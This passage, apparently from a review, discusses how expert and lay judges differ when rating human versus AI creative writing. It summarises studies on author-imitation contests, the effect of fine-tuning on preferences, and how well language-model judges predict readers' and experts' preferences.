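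The distinction between expert and lay judges matters because the two groups often disagree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing compete with three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of comparisons, while the 131 lay judges preferred the AI version. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, experts preferred the AI version in 62 percent of comparisons. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which literary experts also favoured professional writers over AI, while average readers favoured AI.

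A judge that agrees with the public may therefore still disagree with professionals. *Fabula* (2026) reports that Chakrabarty and colleagues found that models from late 2023 couldn't assess passages using criteria designed for creative writing. Newer judges may be better at parts of the task. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and ordinary readers. They predicted experts' preferences slightly better than Creativity Index did, an automatic measure of how little a text borrows from existing writing. The judge's scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted only ordinary readers' preferences, possibly because the judge, like those readers, mistook some unusual but deliberate phrasing for an error.
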